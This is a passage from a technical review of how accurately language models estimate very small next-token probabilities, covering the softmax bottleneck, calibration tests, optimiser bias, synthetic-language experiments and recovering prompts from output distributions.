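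How much the bottleneck distorts real models depends on the rank that real text requires. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 strings in the Pythia models' training text. Izzo then fitted a table of logits with rank 2,560 directly to those frequencies, without the rest of the network. The table matched the frequencies far better than any trained Pythia model did, including models with larger hidden states, so most of the models' error on these strings must come from something other than the bottleneck. But 84,000 contexts are few compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions in the models' training. Izzo also measured the fit by total variation distance, which changes by only 0.00001 when a token's probability rises from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, so a low-rank table could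 fit well by this measure and still be wrong throughout the tail.

The constraint also applies to longer outputs. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) reports that the low-dimensional structure persists when the table covers sequences of several tokens.

### Errors in probability and errors in log-probability

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues also ask how far such errors can go. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution in some context and $\hat{p}$ the model's. Their first theorem assumes that the model underestimates no token's log-probability by more than $\delta$ nats. It then overestimates no token's probability by more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$:

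$$\log p^*_i - \log \hat{p}_i \le \delta \ \text{ for all } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat{p}_i - p^*_i \le 1 - e^{-\delta} \ \text{ for all } i$$

The proof starts from the assumption that every token keeps at least a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability added to one token must be taken from the others. The others have a total true probability of at most 1 and lose at most a fraction $1 - e^{-\delta}$ of it, so the added probability is at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$.

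It follows that any token whose predicted probability exceeds $1 - e^{-\delta}$ has a true probability above zero. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues use this to explain why discarding all tokens below a cut-off before sampling helps. The explanation is hard to apply to the cut-offs people use. The best fixed cut-offs in their own tests were 0.0003 and 0.0009, depending on the size of the model. The theorem covers a cut-off of 0.0009 only if $\delta$ is about 0.0009, meaning that the model underestimates no token, however rare, by more than 0.09%. If it underestimates even one token by half, the guarantee covers only predicted probabilities above 0.5, and a tenfold underestimate raises that threshold to 0.9. Real models surely make errors of that size somewhere in the tail, so small cut-offs must work mostly for another reason, such as the low quality of most tail tokens.

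The theorem limits how much a model can overestimate a token's probability, but not how much it can overestimate the log-probability. If a token's true probability is zero, its true log-probability is minus infinity, so any positive prediction is infinitely too high on the log scale. Log-ratios have the same problem. Suppose the theorem's assumption holds with $\delta = 0.0009$ after both prompts in the example. Even a model this close to perfect could give the token $10^{-5}$ after prompt B when its true probability is $10^{-9}$, since that overestimate is only 0.00001. The whole 9.2-nat difference between the prompts would then be an error. The same assumption rules out the opposite error, in which the model gives a token $10^{-9}$ after prompt A when its true probability is $10^{-5}$.

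### Using the bottleneck to find the errors

If the bottleneck causes an error, the output matrix contains information about which tokens it could affect. At the lowest loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the hidden state is zero, and working this out gives

$$W^\top \hat{p} = W^\top p^*$$

The true distribution must satisfy these $d$ equations. They do not determine it, because there are $V$ unknowns, but they may rule out every distribution that gives a particular token zero probability, in which case the token must be possible. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues add the condition that no true probability exceeds $e^{\delta}$ times the predicted one, and they sample only tokens that must be possible given both the equations and this condition.

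In the three-token model with $h = 2.55$ and $e^{\delta} = 1.9$, the distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) satisfies all the conditions, so token 1 might be impossible. No distribution that satisfies them gives zero to token 2 or token 3. The method therefore rejects token 1 (predicted probability 0.33) but keeps token 3 (0.17). A simple cut-off cannot do this, because if it keeps a token, it also keeps every more probable one.

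After the word "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives the fragment "Sw" a probability of 0.0022 and "Hanson" 0.0017. The method rejects "Sw" and keeps "Hanson". A likely reason for the high probability of "Sw" is that its vector points in a similar direction to that of "Swift", which has 43% of the probability here. But the method also rejects the reasonable surnames "Lee" and "Martin", since a rejection means only that the equations don't show the token to be possible.

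The tests on text used four sizes of GPT-2 and a score called MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text. At a restrictive setting, the method scored about two to three points higher than an otherwise similar cut-off rule at every model size. At looser settings, neither was consistently better, and human raters only narrowly preferred the new method. Using more of the equations raised the score, which is the best evidence in these tests that the bottleneck contributes to the errors. The method assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss in each context, which a trained model only approximates. It improves text quality by choosing which tokens to keep, and does not correct the probabilities in the tail.

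### The most likely tokens and all the others

Several results suggest that the bottleneck has little effect on the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a hidden size of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired accuracy, whatever the vocabulary size. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a randomly initialised output matrix can give accurate probabilities to all of the top $m$ tokens for fairly large $m$. Their experiments on random and trained matrices support the theory, and they therefore doubt that the bottleneck significantly limits language models.

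They also derive a maximum number of probabilities that any trained output matrix can specify. The limit exists because fixing the ratios between the probabilities of $m$ tokens puts $m - 1$ linear conditions on the hidden state. If $m = d + 1$, there are as many conditions as numbers in the hidden state, and normally exactly one hidden state satisfies them. That hidden state then determines all the remaining logits. In GPT-2 XL, this happens at 1,601 tokens, about 3% of the vocabulary. The probabilities of the other 97% aren't necessarily bad, because training has set those tokens' vectors using evidence from many contexts, but the model cannot correct them one at a time in this context.

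Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, study contexts in which $k$ tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. They prove that a model can represent every such distribution if its hidden size is at least $2k$, so a hidden size of 4,096 suffices for up to 2,048 equally likely tokens. If the hidden states are slightly inaccurate, as they are in practice, the required size also grows by a factor that depends on the logarithm of $V/k$. A forum post, *neural networks learn bloom filters*, describes a tiny trained network with this behavior. It put nearly all the probability on whichever set of tokens the author chose, except for rare sets on which it did noticeably worse.

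Being able to represent a distribution does not mean that training will reach it. Zucchet and colleagues solve the training dynamics of the output layer for a single context of this kind. Late in training, the total probability on the impossible tokens is about

$$\frac{k(V-k)}{tV}$$

where $t$ is the amount of training on that context. Each impossible token gets roughly $k/(tV)$. Lowering such a token from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ therefore takes 10,000 times as much training. Nothing in the formula concerns the token itself. In this idealised case, a token could be impossible after both prompts and still show a log-ratio of 9.2 nats, simply because the training text had far more examples resembling prompt A. Comparing it with other tail tokens would expose this.

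The formula also implies that impossible tokens get more probability when more tokens are plausible. To test this in a full network, Zucchet and colleagues built an artificial language in which each word depends only on the previous two, with frequencies taken from a collection of children's stories. They trained a network with four million weights on 100 million tokens of this language. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model put more probability on impossible words when the true distribution was more spread out. Enlarging the hidden state helped in those contexts but made almost no difference where one word was nearly certain.

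This result counts against Hewitt and colleagues' assumption that high-entropy contexts receive less smoothing. They defended it partly by noting that such contexts are common in training, but Izzo reports that the Pythia models have trouble matching the training frequencies for common high-entropy contexts. Neither finding measures individual probabilities near $10^{-5}$, but together they make the assumption look doubtful.

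### The gradient on its way back

Godey and Artzi argue that the main damage happens during training. To update the rest of the network, training software takes $g$, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to the $V$ logits, and multiplies it by $W^\top$, which reduces it to $d$ numbers. Any part of $g$ that is perpendicular to all the columns of $W$ is lost. In models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, they found that the lost part was 95–99% as long as $g$. The surviving part is still 14–31% as long as $g$, rather than 1–5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their lengths combine as in Pythagoras's theorem.

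For a tail token, the more serious effect is what replaces its own slope. When training takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the hidden state, the logit of token $v$ changes by

$$\Delta z_v = -\eta \sum_u (w_v \cdot w_u)\, g_u$$

Every token $u$ contributes to the change in $v$'s logit in proportion to the inner product of its vector with $v$'s. Suppose $v$ has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and a vector of length 1, and another token, predicted with probability 0.5, occurs. If the inner product of their vectors is only 0.01, that token raises $v$'s logit about five million times as strongly as $v$'s own slope lowers it. Godey and Artzi see a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. After the reduction, tokens with low predicted probability receive a larger share of the signal, and most of that share looks like noise.

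They also trained eight models with the same main network of about two billion weights but output layers ranging in rank from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss with a sixteenth as much text. Murugan (2026) objects in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* that lowering the rank also restricts what the model can predict, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient. Murugan trained small models in which only the gradient returning from the output layer had a lower rank. For a model of 2.26 million weights, halving the gradient's rank raised the loss by 0.06 nats, while halving the rank of the output layer itself raised it by 0.18. Most of the harm in that comparison therefore came from restricting the predictions.

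Murugan also points out that the part of $g$ that never reaches the hidden state still updates the token vectors in $W$. Removing it from those updates raised the loss of a smaller model by 0.63 nats, more than any other change to that model. A model probably learns most about an individual rare token through these updates. When the token occurs, its own vector moves strongly towards the current hidden state, and none of the update is lost.

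A second dispute concerns an artificial language in which every text repeats one symbol. Godey and Artzi found that their model could not learn it with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times. Murugan replies that each symbol appeared in only about five separate texts. In a smaller test with the same number of appearances, a model trained on 128 separate texts per symbol learned a similar task perfectly, while one trained on two texts per symbol reached 27% accuracy. This seems enough to explain the failure. The compression of the gradient is real, but these experiments don't show how much it slows the training of large models, and none of them measured the accuracy of tail probabilities. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still treats both the limit on predictions and the compression of the gradient as worth fixing, and adds a second prediction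 pathway to reduce them.

### Tokens that training barely touched

Some tokens hardly ever occur in the training text because developers choose the vocabulary before training, often using a different collection of text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents methods for finding these under-trained tokens, partly by looking for unusual token vectors. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that became a single token and caused strange behaviour in some models.

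The training rule shows what happens to the output vector of a token that never occurs. It starts as a random vector. At every position, training then moves it away from the current hidden state $h$ by an amount proportional to the token's predicted probability:

$$\Delta w_v = -\eta\, p(v)\, h$$

All such tokens get nearly the same push, so the differences between them come largely from their random starting vectors. Most developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step. If they apply it to the output matrix, it gradually erases those differences.

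Weight decay pulls the vector towards zero. A token with a zero vector has a logit of zero in every context, so its log-probability is minus the log of the normalising sum. If that log is 20.7 after prompt A and 11.5 after prompt B, the token has probabilities of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, as in the example. The log-ratio is again 9.2 nats, and it comes entirely from the logits of other tokens.

In one experiment, Murugan took a model that predicts text one byte at a time, with 256 possible outputs, and added 3,840 outputs that were never correct. The average loss barely changed, from 2.259 to 2.264, which is well within the variation between runs. The model had evidently learned to give the extra outputs very little probability in total, though the loss does not depend on how it divides that total among them.

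### Limits on the size of logits

Most language models rescale the hidden state before the output layer, a step called layer normalisation. The forum post *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* explains that this keeps the logits within a bounded region. For a fixed set of weights, every token's probability therefore has a minimum above zero, though it can be extremely small. If the rescaled hidden state has a length of 64 and two token vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the two tokens' logits can differ by up to 64 nats.

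Some models impose a much more definite limit, called logit soft-capping. They pass every logit through a function that flattens out at a chosen cap $c$:

$$z' = c \tanh(z/c)$$

The capped logits all lie between $-c$ and $c$, so no two can differ by more than $2c$, and every probability is greater than $e^{-2c}/V$. Google's Gemma 2 models, released in 2024, use a cap of 30 for their output logits. With a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the floor is around $3 \times 10^{-32}$, far too low to affect a probability of $10^{-9}$. But with a cap of 10, if one token had nearly all the probability, no other could fall below about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and a token at that level might have a much lower probability without the cap.

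Soft-capping also compresses differences well before scores reach the floor. With a cap of 30, scores of −30 and −45 become about −22.8 and −27.2, so a gap of 15 nats shrinks to 4.3. The model trains with the cap in place, so its probabilities already reflect the compression. Software that computes log-probabilities from the uncapped scores would get different probabilities and could greatly exaggerate a log-ratio. Because the function is not linear, the capped table can have a rank above $d + 1$. But the hidden state still has only $d$ numbers, and Godey and Artzi show that with any such function, at most $d$ independent directions of the gradient can reach it.

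## Testing small probabilities against known frequencies

The direct way to check a probability is to repeat the situation many times and count. An event of probability $p$ occurs about $np$ times in $n$ trials, give or take $\sqrt{np}$, so the relative error of the count is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating a probability with an error of 10% requires the event to occur about 100 times. At a probability of $10^{-6}$ this takes 100 million trials, and at $10^{-9}$ it takes 100 billion. A cruder check takes far fewer trials. For example, 300,000 would usually be enough to tell whether the token in the two-prompt example has a true probability of $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The token would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the first case and a 0.03% chance in the second.

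Each trial, however, is one person continuing the same prompt, and collections of human answers are far smaller than this. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared the Pythia models with answers to 3,085 unfinished sentences, each of which at least 100 people had continued with one word. In the best-matching model, words that three people in four had chosen received an average probability of only about 0.25, while words that one person in 100 had chosen received roughly the right probability. The comparison can't go lower, because a word that one person in 100 gave might have a true rate of 0.3% or 3%, and a word that nobody gave has no measured rate.

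### Pooling predictions

A test can get far more trials from ordinary text by pooling all context-token pairs with a probability near $10^{-6}$. The expected number of times such a token comes next is the number of positions multiplied by the total probability that the model gives to such tokens at an average position. In a vocabulary of 50,000, tokens near $10^{-6}$ can total at most 5%, so a test needs at least 2,000 positions to expect 100 occurrences. Tokens near $10^{-9}$ can total at most 0.005%, which raises the minimum to two million positions, about the length of fifteen novels. Real models give tokens a wide range of probabilities, so a real test would need more text, but still a manageable amount.

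However, pooling checks only the average. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) points out that a predictor is fully calibrated if it ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency. Such a predictor would pass the pooled test, but it would give the token in the A/B example the same probability after both prompts and miss a real 10,000-fold difference.

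Dividing the pool into smaller groups can expose some of these errors. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) did this for the end-of-sentence marker. When one English-to-German system predicted the marker with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right only 60% of the time. Its predictions of other tokens were much better calibrated, roughly following the system's overall calibration curve. Tokens in the tail could also be grouped by how common they are or by the kind of text they appear in, but each division increases the amount of text required.

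Full-ECE, the pooled measure from Liu and colleagues, has the form

$$\text{Full-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,|A_m - C_m|$$

Here $B_m$ contains all context-token pairs whose probability falls in bin $m$, $A_m$ is the share of those pairs in which the token occurred, $C_m$ is their average probability, and $N$ is the number of positions. For the lowest bin, $|B_m|A_m/N$ is how often the next token came from the bin, and $|B_m|C_m/N$ is the total probability that the model assigned to the bin at an average position. If both are 1%, the bin's term is zero, no matter how badly the model divides that 1% among the tokens in the bin.

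Full-ECE therefore tests the tail's total probability, which is also what the training loss controls best. Liu and colleagues found that the score hardly depended on the number of bins and fell steadily during the training of Baichuan-2 7B, a Chinese model. To test tail calibration, one would instead need to use bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, such as one for each factor of ten, and compute the ratio of $A_m$ to $C_m$ in each.

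### Head and tail in real models

Kumar and Sarawagi came closer to such a test. For three translation systems, they took all predictions with a probability below each of a series of thresholds and compared their total probability with how often they were correct. Two systems built on an older kind of network gave their tails too little probability and their most likely tokens too much. The third, a Transformer (the design that nearly all language models now use), did the opposite.

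The training objective is the most likely reason for the change of direction. The Transformer's developers had used label smoothing, which puts extra probability in the tail. Kumar and Sarawagi had looked at the tail partly because they suspected the softmax bottleneck, but label smoothing is a simpler explanation. The errors could be large. When an English-to-Vietnamese system was most confident, its average confidence was 0.98, but it was right only 82% of the time. All the other tokens together had 2% of the probability at those positions and should have had 18%.

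Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran the broadest test of recent models, using 45 public models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families and 96 recent web texts. They fitted corrections that could use only a model's own predictions, then measured how much each correction lowered the loss on held-out texts. If a model is calibrated, no such correction can lower its loss. The corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%.

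This is good evidence that the models' larger probabilities are calibrated, but weak evidence about the tail. One correction changed the top token's probability and rescaled the rest together, so it could not reveal errors in the other tokens' relative probabilities. Others could adjust the whole distribution, but they were fitted to 140 texts with about 134,000 predictions, in which a token that occurs once in a million positions would probably never appear. Errors in the tail also barely change the loss. If a model's loss is 2.5 nats per token, 0.34% of it is 0.0085 nats, nearly three times the increase from doubling a tail that should total 1%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that small gains put no upper limit on the remaining calibration error.

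Other recent measures are even less sensitive to errors in small probabilities. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Brier score for single tokens, and Nakkiran and colleagues smooth their calibration curves over a width of 0.05, which is 50,000 times a probability of $10^{-6}$. No published study appears to have tested whether tokens given a probability of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-9}$ by a current large model occur at those rates. The test would be easy for anyone with an open-weight model and enough new text, so it probably hasn't been done more because of a lack of interest than because of any technical obstacle.

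### Sentences from an artificial language

Researchers can avoid the shortage of data by creating an artificial language whose probabilities they know. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text. They then sampled sentences from it at a temperature of 0.85 to serve as the language, and trained other models to imitate that language. The generating model gives the exact probability of any sentence, and the log probabilities of the examples in the paper range from about −17 to −87 nats.

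They trained new models on a million of these sentences: small and medium versions of GPT-2, and an LSTM, an older kind of network. They then scored 500,000 fresh sentences $x$ by

$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the new model's probability and $p_L$ the true one. Most of the errors were negative, meaning that the models underestimated the sentences, and the errors grew faster than in proportion as the sentences became rarer.

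An average below zero is less informative than it looks, because it is mathematically inevitable. When the test sentences come from the true language, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_L}\bigl[\log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)\bigr] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(p_L \,\|\, p_M)$$

The right-hand side is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures mismatch and is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. Any imperfect model would therefore show underestimation on average. LeBrun and colleagues also found that the errors were worst for rare sentences, with no matching overestimation of common ones.

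More training on the same sentences did not help with new ones. After about five passes, the medium GPT-2 gave nearly perfect probabilities to the sentences it had trained on, both rare and common, but still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences. Testing a model on text it has already seen can therefore make its small probabilities look far more accurate than they are.

LeBrun and colleagues next trained the models on 500,000 new sentences in each of 60 rounds, 30 million in all. The error fell at first and then levelled off over most of the range. The medium model's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell from 25.4 with a million sentences to 21.6 with 30 million. This is a gain of about 0.16 nats per token, which multiplies the probability of a 20-token sentence by roughly 26. The large GPT-2 reached a perplexity of only 21.3.

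This plateau may not apply to current models. Thirty million sentences of at most 128 tokens contain fewer than four billion tokens, while the larger of the two models that Liu and colleagues used to compare calibration measures was trained on a trillion. The models in the experiment also had well under a billion weights. However, their task was easier than modeling real language because the imitating GPT-2 models had the same design as the generator. The underestimation also appeared when LeBrun and colleagues used a pretrained GPT-2 as the generator, and when they sampled at a temperature of 1.

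To find where the missing probability had gone, the researchers created 15 million strings by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens in the test sentences, with up to 30 changes per sentence. The model's estimates were about right after a few changes but became too high after more. It also overestimated most random strings of tokens. Among strings with the same true probability in the artificial language, the model gave too little probability to the natural ones and too much to the scrambled ones. Pooling the two groups would therefore cancel some of the error, and raising or lowering all small probabilities by the same factor would not correct it.

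LeBrun and colleagues also varied the temperature of the artificial language between 0.70 and 1.15 and found smaller errors at higher temperatures. Some of the difference may arise because they compared sentences of equal probability, and a sentence with a log probability of −60 nats is much more unusual in a language with little variety than in one with a lot.

### Two million numbers

Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, used a simpler language whose probabilities they could set themselves. It consists of the numbers from zero to two million written out in English, such as "forty six thousand seven hundred and seven". The vocabulary has 37 entries, and the model has 6.3 million weights. For each experiment, they drew a sample a tenth the size of the language and trained a new model on it. Fewer than 1% of the numbers these models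 produced were malformed.

If all the numbers are equally likely, each has a probability of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so this is a direct test of very small probabilities for whole outputs. Ranga and colleagues estimated the KL divergence as half the mean squared error in log-probability. Doubling their estimate and taking the square root gives the typical size of an error in log-probability.

| Pattern in the true probabilities | KL before training | KL after training | Typical error after training |
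|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers equally likely | 0.228 | 0.004 | 9% |
| Wave repeating every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 | 13% |
| Rising steadily with the number | 0.387 | 0.029 | 27% |
| Wave repeating every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 | 3.4-fold |
| Binomial, concentrated around one million | 82.1 | 24.9 | over 1,000-fold |

An error of 9% is small for outputs with a probability of one in two million, especially since the model had never seen most of the numbers. The model could achieve this because the wording of a number contains the information required to estimate its probability. Numbers that share a long opening sequence of words are close in size, and numbers that end in the same word have the same last digit, which determines their position in a wave that repeats every ten numbers.

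The wording of a number does not show its remainder after division by three. To find it, a model would have to add up the digits or do something equivalent, and this model did not learn to. In the true distribution, the most likely third of the numbers were about 14 times as probable as the least likely third. The model gave all the numbers about the same probability, so it overestimated the least likely third roughly 7.5-fold and underestimated the most likely third by about half. A pooled test would miss these errors because the model predicts about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for every number, which is the correct rate averaged over all three groups.

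In the binomial test, the plotted probabilities around the peak matched the true ones well, even though the measured error was large. Ranga and colleagues explain that the KL divergence is very sensitive to probabilities near zero. The 1,000-fold figure is also based on a mean of squares, which a few extreme errors can dominate, so it may not describe most of the numbers. The result shows that a distribution can look right on an ordinary plot and still contain very large errors on a logarithmic scale.

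The models also showed one consistent bias. When all numbers were equally likely, they gave too much probability to numbers that often form part of longer ones, such as the numbers from one to ten and the multiples of ten. "One" was the most overestimated. About 55% of the numbers in the language begin with the word "one", so the true probability that a number ends after an initial "one" is just under $10^{-6}$. In longer numbers, a "one" that follows "and" is very often the last word. The model probably applies some of that pattern to an initial "one", where it is wrong. The token that ends the number would then be a tail token whose probability is too high because of evidence from the wrong contexts. This error directly raises the probability of the output "one", because no other step is improbable enough to offset it.

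### What the optimiser does to rare tokens

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) used an artificial language to study a different source of error, the optimiser. Training pushes a rare token's probability up when the token appears and slightly down when it doesn't. If the software simply adds these pushes, they cancel out at the right probability. But most developers use Adam, which divides each push by a running estimate of the size of recent pushes. The estimate jumps when a rare token appears, which shrinks the upward push. It then decays while the token is absent, so the many small downward pushes count for more and more.

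The size of the bias depends on how long the running estimate remembers. With the Adam setting $\beta_2$ at 0.95, the memory is about 20 training steps, and at 0.999 it is about 1,000. Let $q$ be the token's frequency and $B$ the number of predictions in each step. The relevant quantity is the average number of steps between appearances, measured in units of the memory:

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB}$$

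Kar proves that, for a simplified version of Adam and a token that appears at long, regular intervals, the probability settles at $\kappa / \bigl(2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)\bigr)$ times the true frequency. This is 77% of the true frequency at $\kappa = 1$ and 3% at $\kappa = 10$. Lowering the learning rate does not change this fraction. In simulations with random intervals, the bias at high $\kappa$ was even larger.

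Kar then trained a small network on a language of 2,048 tokens in which each token depends only on the one before. The vocabulary also had 2,048 entries that never occurred. With Adam's $\beta_2$ at 0.95, the average probability the network gave rare tokens across contexts was about a fifteenth of their frequency. With $\beta_2$ at 0.999, this underestimate almost disappeared. The optimiser had an even greater effect on the entries that never occurred. With the same data and network, their average log-probability was −13.5 under plain gradient descent and −27.4 under Adam with $\beta_2$ at 0.95, which correspond to probabilities of about $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-12}$.

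It is not known whether large models have a measurable bias of this kind. Kar notes that pretraining uses millions of tokens per step, which keeps $\kappa$ below 1 for all but extremely rare tokens. Fine-tuning with small batches, however, could affect a substantial part of the vocabulary. The theory also concerns tokens that are rare in the language as a whole, so the bias would not explain a probability of $10^{-9}$ for a common token like "Paris" in a sentence about plumbing.

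### Rare tokens and rare sentences

Some of these results seem to conflict. Smoothing gives improbable tokens too much probability, yet LeBrun and colleagues found that improbable sentences get too little. Both can be true of one model. Suppose that at every step a model gives 2% of its probability to tokens that cannot occur there and divides the other 98% correctly among those that can. It overestimates every impossible token. It also underestimates every proper sentence of 30 tokens, because the sentence loses 2% at each step:

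$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

The sentence has lost about 45% of its probability to strings with at least one impossible token. There are so many of these strings that each gets only a minute share, but the true probability of each is zero.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because then all sentences of the same length would lose the same proportion of their probability. LeBrun and colleagues tested whether small errors accumulating at a constant rate could account for their results by multiplying the average error per token by sentence length. The real errors on long sentences were larger. Rare sentences must therefore contain tokens that lose much more than the average. A plausible cause is a tail that has about the right total probability but is too flat, with too little difference in probability between an unusual word that fits and an absurd one. If a model gives one fitting word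 a tenth of its true probability, the sentence loses 2.3 nats at that word, almost four times as much as it loses from 30 steps at 2% each.

The findings also seem to conflict partly because people examine different texts. As explained above, a model on average underestimates the probabilities of sentences from the true language, such as human writing. By the same calculation, it on average overestimates the probabilities of sentences sampled from the model itself, because it is most likely to produce the strings it overestimates.

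One rare token can also spoil the rest of a generated text, as in Hewitt and colleagues' 5-gram model. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* analyses a simplified version, in which the average randomness rises at every step by an amount proportional to the chance of producing such a token. Even a 2% chance per step would put at least one such token in 45% of 30-token outputs.

### Prompts that state the odds

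Another kind of test uses prompts that contain the information needed to calculate the correct probability. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. "Red" and "blue" should each have a probability of about 50% as the next word. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave "red" 99.7%, which left at most 0.3% for "blue". A post-trained model can therefore give a very low probability to an outcome that should occur about half the time.

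The errors followed simple patterns. GPT-4o mini often chose whichever colour the prompt named first, regardless of the numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B often chose the one named second. Instruction tuning generally raised the total probability of the valid answers, but concentrated too much of it on one of them. These models are now old, but Baldelli and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which frontier models still could not sample directly from a requested distribution, although they could convert random numbers supplied in the prompt into samples from it.

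To improve this, Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned models on prompts asking for one random number from a named distribution. They trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others. The fine-tuning cut the typical distance between the sampled numbers and the target distribution by a factor of two to four. It also helped with requests that state no odds, such as naming a random city. For Qwen3-14B, one version of the method raised the average number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability from 3.5 to 536.

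Their tests draw 1,000 samples per prompt, which is too few to measure probabilities far below one in a thousand. Even so, they exposed a large tail error in one untrained model, GPT-OSS-20B. When asked for a draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, which exceeds 10 about once in a hundred million draws, it once answered with a number around $10^{31}$. For distributions with no upper or lower limit, the training method also cuts off the most extreme values and adds their probability to the nearest values that remain, so its targets are inaccurate in the tails.

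## What information the tail carries

A small probability can have the wrong size and still be useful. Suppose three tokens have true probabilities of $10^{-5}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$, and a model gives each one a hundredth of its true probability. The model's estimates are miscalibrated, but their order and ratios are correct. A predictor can also be calibrated while ignoring the context, if it always gives each token its overall frequency.

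It helps to separate three properties of a small probability. Its level is its size, which the tests against known frequencies examine. Its rank is its place among the alternatives in the same context. Its change is the distance that the log-probability of the same output moves from one context to another. A log-ratio relies only on the change. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the errors in the log-probability after prompts A and B, then

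$$\text{measured log-ratio} = \text{true log-ratio} + (e_B - e_A)$$

An error that is the same after both prompts cancels in the log-ratio. But if the model gives every tail token a hundredth of its correct probability after prompt A and the correct probability after prompt B, the log-ratio is 4.6 nats too high, even though the model ranks the tail tokens perfectly after both prompts.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a meaningful change between two small probabilities. SmolLM2-135M, a very small base model, gives "airplane" a probability of 0.000033 after "A computer is an" and 0.0055 after "A computer is not an". Both are small partly because dozens of other words would fit in either sentence, but the rise of 5.1 nats in log-probability correctly reflects the word "not". This example is only weak evidence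 that other log-ratios will be sensible. When Richardson and colleagues tested models systematically on negation and on whether their predictions were consistent with one another, current base models did poorly, and larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

The strongest evidence that tail probabilities carry information comes from attempts to recover a prompt from a model's next-token distribution alone. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Language Model Inversion*. They first took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's distributions for the two versions at later points in the text. The KL divergence between the distributions can become negligible far from the swapped word, because it depends mostly on the likely tokens. But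 many of the bits that store the distributions still differed, and they concluded that much of the information about earlier words remains in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

Differing bits alone are weak evidence, since a function that scrambled its input would produce them too. In their more demanding main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained a second network, the inverter, on more than two million prompts, each paired with the distribution that Meta's Llama 2 7B produced after it. The inverter took the logarithms of all 32,000 probabilities as input and generated a guess at the prompt. It reproduced 27% of unseen prompts exactly for the base model and 23% for the chat version. A similar network given only text generated by the chat model reproduced none exactly.

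They then applied top-k and top-p truncation to the distribution before passing it to the inverter. Recovery got worse unless they kept almost all of the distribution, which they took as a sign that the tail carries significant information. In a second test, however, they kept only some of the probabilities and set the rest to the average. The most likely tokens helped most, and the least likely ones were only slightly more useful than a random selection.

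A later paper, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), explains how both results can hold. It uses the fact that the probabilities of any $d + 1$ tokens, likely or unlikely, normally determine the whole hidden state, a vector of length $d$. The differences between the tokens' log-probabilities are linear functions of the hidden state, so an inverter can learn to recover it without knowing the output vectors.

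Nazir and colleagues gave an inverter only the probabilities of a random set of $d + 100$ tokens, about 4,200 for Llama 2 7B. This is an eighth of the vocabulary, and nearly all of it is tail tokens. The inverter recovered 27% of the base model's prompts and 24% of the chat model's, doing as well as an inverter given the full distribution. The tail therefore contains essentially all the information in the distribution, but it is redundant, because the top 4,200 tokens should contain the same information. The losses from milder truncation in the earlier experiments probably came from the inverter, which was trained on complete distributions. A list of only the top 20 tokens, however, does leave most of the hidden state undetermined.

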